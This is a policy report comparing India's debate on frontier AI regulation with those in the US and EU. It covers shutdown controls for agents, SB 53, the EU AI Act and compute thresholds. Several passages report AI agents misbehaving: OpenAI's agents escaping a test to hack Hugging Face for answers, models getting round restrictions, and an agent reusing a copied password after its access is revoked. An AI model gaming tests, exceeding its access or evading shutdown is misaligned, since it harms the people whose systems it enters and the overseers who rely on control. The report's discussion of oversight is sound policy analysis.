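The Pune company could switch the agent off, the hospital could change the password, and the developer could cut off the company's access to the model. If the company ran an open-weight model on its own machines instead, the developer could do nothing.

The government has more power here than people often assume. Under the 2022 Directions, CERT-In can order a company to take action in response to a cyber incident, so it can probably tell the Pune company to disconnect its agent, although the Directions do not mention shutting down AI systems. Ignoring a direction under the act can bring up to a year in prison, a fine or both. Once the relevant part of the data protection act takes effect, the Data Protection Board will also be able to order urgent measures after a breach.

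The developer is harder to reach. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets the government block public access to online information on grounds such as national security and public order, and India used it to ban TikTok in 2020. The government might be able to block a developer's website or app this way, but a case involving one hospital's records may not meet those grounds. The section was also not designed for a private connection between a company and an AI model. A block would cut off every other Indian user and leave the model running in America.

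No Indian law requires developers to test whether a model is likely to hack into hospitals, and no Indian authority can order them to fix or withdraw a model that fails such a test. The AI Safety Institute can at most advise. Mali argues that the institute can study the risk, but that India still needs safety rules, a warning system and a way to intervene in an emergency.

### Old laws or a new one

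The government has long maintained that existing laws are enough, and parts of the hospital case support that view. Section 43 covers unauthorised access whether a teenager, a virus or an AI agent is responsible, so Parliament did not have to foresee AI agents for the law to cover them. A law that defined a frontier model in 2027 might become outdated much sooner.

The government can also change rules under existing law quickly. In February 2026 MeitY amended its rules for online platforms without returning to Parliament, and platforms now have two to three hours to remove unlawful AI content. Parliament passed the data protection act in August 2023, but its main duties are not due to start until almost four years later. An AI act could easily take as long.

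Small firms are another reason for caution. Sagar Vishnoi, co-founder of the AI advisory firm Future Shift Labs, pointed out in NDTV's *AI Consultation Paper* that many Indian companies using agents have four or five people, or just one. Such a company cannot hire a compliance team to fill in forms about catastrophic risk.

But the worry about small firms is a reason to write a narrow law, which could apply only to the few developers that train frontier models. Such a law might even help the Pune company by making the developer pay when the fault lies in the model.

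In March, Parliament's IT committee asked the government to explore a comprehensive AI law, going further than its earlier request for rules on AI-generated content. The published reasons were financial fraud, intimidation and deepfakes, so the recommendation suggests impatience with present harms more than concern about frontier models.

Rohit Kumar, founding partner of the policy firm The Quantum Hub, made a broader complaint at a conference in October. He said India's technology laws "essentially come down to safe harbour", meaning platforms' immunity for what their users post, The Indian Express reported. The hospital case shows that this is an exaggeration, since sections 43 and 66 do not concern users' posts. But he is right that the immunity rules are a poor model for AI. He wanted early, flexible rules that specify the outcome and let companies work out how to achieve it. Such a rule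 might require a developer to show that its agents stay within their permissions, without prescribing which software to use.

Parliament would have to vote on a duty to test AI models before release, whether it amended the Information Technology Act or passed a separate AI act. MeitY can improve incident reporting by itself, but its failed advisory of March 2024 suggests that it cannot make such testing mandatory.

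A power to stop AI systems would need limits, because a government could misuse it to block a chatbot whose answers it disliked. The same advisory followed a complaint about a chatbot's answer on Narendra Modi. Parliament could reduce the risk of misuse by restricting the power to dangerous behaviour, making each order expire within days and letting the company appeal to a court.

### What experts want from the consultation

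Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source* reports that Vaishnaw's themes for the consultation paper also include cybersecurity and algorithmic harm. The themes are broad enough to cover almost anything, and the experts' requests were similarly varied.

Vishnoi told NDTV that India was "already two to three years late" and should start with harms that are already happening. He listed deepfakes, AI agents whose mistakes nobody is accountable for, the effects of companion bots on children, and automated decisions that deny people welfare, credit or jobs because of their religion, caste or gender. He also wanted incident reporting, shared liability between developers and small businesses, and a free checklist in Indian languages for small firms on how to handle data and stop an agent. The educator Ansh Mehra wanted changes to what schools teach, though that would be an odd fit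 for a law on AI safety.

Mali's proposals dealt more directly with frontier risk. Besides insurance, he asked for mandatory evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reporting, classification of agents by risk, liability rules and a way for humans to override or shut down an agent.

Vaishnaw has insisted that people must keep control of AI agents, but has not explained what this means technically. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of AiEnsured gave NDTV the most useful answer. He said human control required "blocking new tool calls, revoking access, cancelling pending jobs and displaying action statuses". In the hospital case, the Pune company would have to be able to do four things:

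- Stop the agent from using any more software tools, such as the one that copies files.
- Cancel every password and permission that the agent holds.
- Cancel tasks that the agent has already scheduled, such as a download due to start at midnight.
- See which actions the agent has finished and which are still under way.

If the agent had passed half the job to a second agent, a single off switch might stop the first but leave the second copying records. Padmanabhuni therefore wanted companies to test the controls mid-task and when one agent hands work to another.

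He also noted that stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. The Pune company could shut its agent down in a second and still have 40,000 stolen records on its servers. It would need a recovery procedure and an audit trail to find every copy. Agents that make payments also need a safeguard against paying the same bill twice if they are restarted halfway through a job.

Padmanabhuni wanted the requirements to depend on what a system can do, such as the tools it can use and the decisions it can carry out, rather than on whether its seller calls it an agent. Otherwise a company could avoid the rules by calling its product an assistant. He would start with banks, which handle money and sensitive data for large numbers of customers.

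These controls would work well on an agent that does not resist, but they are less certain to work on a frontier model that finds ways around restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did in July. An agent that had copied a second password before anyone revoked the first could log in again. The controls would therefore have to be outside the agent's reach, and the tests would have to include a model trying to get past them.

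CERT-In could start on such tests before Parliament passes a law. In June and July 2026 it ran ten exercises on frontier AI cyber threats for 1,470 people from 345 organisations, including some in healthcare, according to Asianet Newsable's *Govt aware of AI-enabled cyber threats, taking steps*. It could use a future exercise to release an AI agent into a sealed copy of a hospital's network, with fake patient records, and time how long staff take to notice it and shut it out.

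## How the debate compares with those in the United States and the European Union

Developers of frontier models already have binding duties in California and the European Union, while officials in Delhi are still vetting a consultation paper. *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024) described comprehensive legislation in the EU and voluntary commitments in the United States. Since then, American states have begun to pass laws on frontier AI, the European Commission has gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on the largest models, and India has decided that it wants a law too.

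The debates in India, the United States and the European Union can be compared on four points: who raised frontier risk, where people argued about it, what binding rules followed, and what the government says about pacing.

### Warnings in Washington

In the United States, the heads of frontier AI companies warned Congress early. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong", and suggested a federal agency to license the most capable models. That July Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the same subcommittee that within two or three years AI might allow many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, computer scientists who had no frontier company to promote, testified at the same hearing as Amodei. The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and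 the Republican Josh Hawley, published a licensing plan in September 2023, but it never became law.

In October 2023, acting without Congress, President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about safety tests on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a measure of computing work. Donald Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term. Some Indian officials want a statute because they doubt that they can restrain a model by executive order. They might also note how quickly such an order can be undone.

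Employees spoke up next. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking companies not to punish people who warned the public about risks. Employees issued another letter in July 2026, about two months before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Indian politicians and columnists have mostly had to quote these American insiders, as Nirmala Sitharaman did with Coxon, because nobody has worked on a frontier model at an Indian company.

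Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a leaked prospectus for a share sale, which laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus so that shareholders cannot later complain, which makes the warning weaker evidence than testimony to the Senate.

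### What the states passed

With Congress deadlocked, the debate moved to California, where the legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. It would have required developers to be able to switch off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

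California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed at large ones could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill ignored where a system was used and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

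The Indian columnist Ajay Kumar has since made nearly the opposite complaint about Europe. He wrote in Business Standard that the EU's law focuses mainly on how and where people use a system, but that regulators also need to consider what the model could become capable of doing. The July break-in at Hugging Face supports his argument. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, which is far from a high-risk use, so a regulator who looked only at the use would have seen no reason to worry. Newsom was right that a model's size is a poor measure of its danger, but that is a reason to test its capabilities as well as look at how it is used.

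Newsom then asked a group of researchers for advice and in September 2025 signed a milder law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
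- publish a report when they release a new frontier model
- send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their own internal use of models
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger

SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers. It does not let California stop a release, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. That is less than a millionth of the roughly $1.4 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was recently seeking money, so bad publicity is probably a stronger incentive than the fine.

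The Hugging Face break-in may not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. Loss of control qualifies only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can qualify, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the agents, which escaped a test to look for answers, met these conditions.

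New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature had passed a version that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped the ban and came much closer to California's law, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois legislators also took up frontier safety in SB 315.

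State AI bills in the United States can face opposition from the White House, as one did in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator and former Google employee, proposed HB 286, which would have required safety plans and incident reports from the largest developers. In February 2026 the Republican White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill failed in the state senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in a primary by more than two to one, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

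Much of the US debate is now about preemption, the power of Congress to override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Five months later Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, argued at a conference in December 2026 that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but objected to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Schruers's argument is reasonable for consumer laws, which can apply to anyone with a website, but not for frontier laws whose main duties begin at $500 million in revenue.

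### The White House and the new Congress

Trump called the September warnings a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", mocked Amodei by name and said that new rules would ruin American firms while China raced ahead, Subimal Bhattacharjee wrote in the Hindustan Times.

Trump's administration has been less dismissive in practice. In June it cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models on security grounds. The same month, Trump signed an order for a framework under which developers could voluntarily submit advanced models for federal review. Semafor reported that officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but would not say whether they planned to publish it.

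On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The name sounds more dramatic than it is. Under an order that he signed the same day, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), federal agencies must say "super intelligence" where they used to say "artificial intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the new term covers the same technologies as the old one.)

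The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the one-page text calls for four layers of control at each company. The company monitors what its models can do, including whether they break into other systems unintentionally. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports.

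Those checks match the summer's failures fairly well. But the accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Trump could only call it "morally binding". Amodei described it as "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. On the day of the signing, Basu points out, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team would not have helped much if its bosses ignored it, but the outside auditor might have if it could speak to someone other than the company.

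The US midterm elections of 3 November changed the prospects for a law. Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They have promised to investigate AI companies, and they and outside groups want to examine how those companies disclose safety incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has no equivalent in India's Parliament. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus plans to use its contacts in industry, government and intelligence to find out why and brief Congress.

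Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The poll combined the two subjects, and on the same day voters passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. Many voters may therefore have been thinking about electricity bills rather than the risk of extinction from AI.

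The most advanced US federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The original text would have stopped states from adding duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. In November Trahan proposed allowing stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that she is also adding audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

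He may matter more than the size of the Democratic majority suggests, because Trump can veto any bill and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. If everyone voted and every Democrat supported the bill, an override would still need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. For now the United States has no general federal law on frontier AI.

### How general-purpose models entered the EU's AI Act

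The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when few people outside the industry had used a large language model. The proposal sorted AI systems by use. A few uses, such as social scoring, would be illegal. High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, would be subject to strict duties, and most other uses would be subject to few or none. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly because customers decide what to use them for.

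National governments began adding text on general-purpose AI to the draft Act in late 2021. The European Parliament went further after ChatGPT appeared. In April 2023 a group of its members, including the two leading the negotiations, responded to the open letter that had asked laboratories to pause. They found parts of the letter alarmist but agreed that very powerful AI needed attention, and promised rules for such models. In June Parliament adopted a version of the Act that placed duties on their makers. That September Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, in her annual address, quoted a statement by AI researchers and executives that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

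France, Germany and Italy opposed the rules in November 2023, arguing that model makers should follow codes of conduct instead. France and Germany had start-ups to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and both companies had lobbied against strict rules. In December the negotiators agreed on a compromise. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have to document it, but only those whose models posed systemic risk would have to meet safety duties. The EU uses "systemic risk" to mean the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

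The final Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024. Recital 110, one of the explanatory passages before its articles, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The quoted phrase comes from the Bletchley declaration, which India signed in November 2023, but India also helped to write summit declarations that left it out.

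### What developers in Europe must do

Article 55 gives the developer of a model with systemic risk four main duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce the risks the model creates across the EU. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the machines that run it from intruders.

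In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with the Act. Its safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories also agree to give the Commission a safety report by the time they release a model, with a short delay allowed in some cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission that they comply by other means.

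The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Its AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the source code. The Commission can then require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No Indian authority has any of these powers over a foreign developer, and neither does California.

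The Act applies to models that companies put on the EU market and still largely excludes earlier research and testing, the stage at which the summer's incidents occurred. Most of the activity in the July break-in came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the company could argue that the Act did not cover it. California's law is better on this point because it addresses internal use directly.

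The EU has postponed much of the rest of its AI Act. Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and education were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices will start on 2 August 2028. Companies had lobbied for a delay, and the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready.

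Because of the delay, the EU can now enforce its rules on catastrophic risk, while people turned down for a job or a loan by faulty software must wait for theirs. The EU postponed the hiring rules because of standards and cost, not to make time for loss of control, so the delay does not show that frontier risk crowds out present harms, as some in the Indian debate argue it does.

The Act sets no limit on how fast a developer can improve its models, and the Commission wants Europe to build more AI. At the Paris summit in 2025, von der Leyen announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for it, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. European companies' loudest calls for a pause that year were for pausing the law, not AI development.

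### The computing threshold and where Sarvam falls

Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications) is presumed to have the high-impact capabilities that create systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing it.

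There is a standard way to estimate the figure:

*training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

For each token, or small piece of text, each parameter in use takes about two operations to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct it, which gives the six. "Active" matters because many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their parts.

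Sarvam's largest published model is of this kind. It has 105 billion parameters but uses only about 10 billion of them for each token. If Sarvam trained it on about 12 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × 10 billion × 12 trillion, or 7.2 × 10^23 operations. That is about 7% of the European threshold. Both inputs are approximate, so it is worth seeing how far they would have to be wrong:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Share of EU threshold |
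|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam's 105-billion model | 10 billion | 12 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7% |
| The same, with twice the text | 10 billion | 24 trillion | 1.4 × 10^24 | 14% |
| The same, if every parameter were active | 105 billion | 12 trillion | 7.6 × 10^24 | 76% |
| A hypothetical trillion-parameter model | 100 billion | 12 trillion | 7.2 × 10^24 | 72% |
| The same, with more text | 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 120% |

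Sarvam's current model is below the European threshold on any plausible assumption. The trillion-parameter model that the company is working towards might exceed it if the same proportion of parameters were active and the model were trained on somewhat more text. Sarvam would then have to meet the safety duties if it sold the model in Europe. It would still be exempt under the American threshold of 10^26, which is ten times higher. Indian officials have considered a computing threshold partly because it would exempt local start-ups, but whether it exempts Sarvam's next model could depend on whether they copy the European or the American figure.

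The compute threshold can also miss capable models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that its V3 model of December 2024 had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Those figures imply about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold, yet the model competed with the best American ones of its day. India would therefore need a power like the European Commission's to designate a dangerous model below the threshold, and somebody able to test it.

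### Does Europe swat innovation?

Ashwini Vaishnaw told the NDTV conference in October that the European approach is to "swat" every innovation early, the Hindustan Times reported. A year earlier he had made the argument more mildly, saying that Europe tilts towards "passing laws, creating regulatory bodies" while India lets technology evolve first, according to The New Indian Express' *India adopts techno-legal path for AI safety*.

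Some evidence supports him. The Commission proposed its law before ChatGPT existed, and the law bans some uses outright, including most software that infers employees' emotions at work. A company will have to assess and document a high-risk system before putting it on the market. That is a real burden for a five-person start-up, and the postponement suggests that European governments came to agree.

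But Vaishnaw's description is wrong for frontier models. The safety duties did not begin until almost three years after ChatGPT's release. Developers do not need the Commission's permission to launch a model, and most research before launch is exempt. The Act also requires every member state to take part in a regulatory sandbox, an idea that India's own Guidelines favour. Based on the estimate for Sarvam, a company can build a model with 105 billion parameters and remain far below the safety threshold.

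India may end up stricter than Europe. If the vetting that Indian officials have discussed required developers to wait for approval before a release, Vaishnaw would be proposing a control that the EU left out of its AI Act.

### The three debates side by side

| | United States | European Union | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised frontier risk | Company heads, employees and researchers | Members of Parliament, researchers and the Commission's president | MeitY's own committee in 2025, then academics, columnists and ministers reacting to American warnings |
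| Where people argued about it | Senate hearings, state legislatures and an election campaign | Negotiations between Parliament, governments and the Commission | Newspapers, conferences and ministries, with little in Parliament |
| Binding rules on frontier models | State laws in California and, from January 2027, New York; no general federal law | The AI Act, with Commission powers since August 2026 | None; a consultation paper on a law is in preparation |
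| Government's view of pacing | Trump rejects it and favours self-policing | No limit on speed; safety duties alongside public investment | No reason to pause Indian research; the race "has to be moderated by safety" |

The last phrase in the table comes from Vaishnaw's October speech, reported in the Hindustan Times, in which he also placed India among the world's top three or four AI "ecosystems". None of the three governments has adopted pacing in Amodei's sense. They differ much more over who should check the models than over whether to slow their development.

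### Why the three differ

The obvious explanation is that countries are lenient with the companies they host. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 largest AI companies were in California (Fortune, 2024). France and Germany, which had their own start-ups to protect, tried to soften the AI Act. The EU as a whole has few frontier developers, so most of the Act's burden falls on foreign companies.

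If hosting frontier developers deterred governments from regulating, India should have regulated first, because it hosts none. California passed a law even though most of the leading companies are there. Hosting developers seems to affect how strict a law is more than whether one exists. It also affects what a government can enforce. California can take a local company to court, and the EU can threaten to shut a company out of a rich market. India would have to rely on access to a market with many users but few paying customers.

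Differences in legislatures and campaigning explain more of the contrast. California's legislators could pass a second bill a year after the first was vetoed, and the European Parliament could insist on its rules for powerful models against the wishes of three large governments. AI safety campaigners had offices and years of practice in both Washington and Brussels. In India, a backbencher's bill has almost no chance of passing, so the subject had to wait until ministers took an interest. Indian parliamentary committees have asked for AI rules but cannot write them.

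Even with a strong legislature, the United States has passed no frontier safety law in the three years since Congress heard detailed warnings in 2023. But senators' power to question Altman under oath has kept the subject in public view. Indian voters have had no comparable chance to watch a minister or an executive answer questions about loss of control.

Indian officials are most likely to give income as the explanation. The World Bank's October report on AI in poorer countries advised them to rely first on voluntary standards and existing laws, and to keep investing in electricity, internet access and education, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*. That was India's policy until this autumn. At the report's launch, S. Krishnan of MeitY said that times had changed since it was written and that the existential risks were now "laid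 out far more explicitly". He then pointed out that the report's advice on regulation resembled what India had proposed earlier.

A poor country has better uses for scarce officials than copying the EU's whole AI Act. But developing countries do not all make the same choice. Vietnam passed an AI law in December 2025, and Brazil's Senate approved a broad AI bill a year earlier. A narrow law on a few foreign developers would also cost much less to run than rules for every hospital and employer. India's low income is therefore a good reason to have put off broad rules, but a weaker reason to have put off a narrow law.

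Legal tradition affects the form of the rules. The EU has long made manufacturers show that toys and machines are safe before selling them, and its AI Act extends that approach to software. The United States relies more on disclosure, lawsuits and experiments by individual states. India often leaves rule-making to the regulator of each industry. On 30 October its telecom regulator proposed making phone companies answerable for the AI in their networks, including AI they buy from suppliers, and requiring them to report serious failures, according to the Hindustan Times. This approach works when a risk is confined to one industry, but frontier models are used in every industry and their developers don't answer to any of these regulators.

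Tradition can change, though, and India's data protection act already borrows heavily from European ideas. California's SB 53 and the European code both provide for companies to publish or report similar plans for handling catastrophic risks, so Indian officials would not have to choose between the two systems. They could ask any developer selling in India for the safety plans and reports it already prepares for Sacramento and Brussels. This would cost the company little and give Indian testers a starting point.
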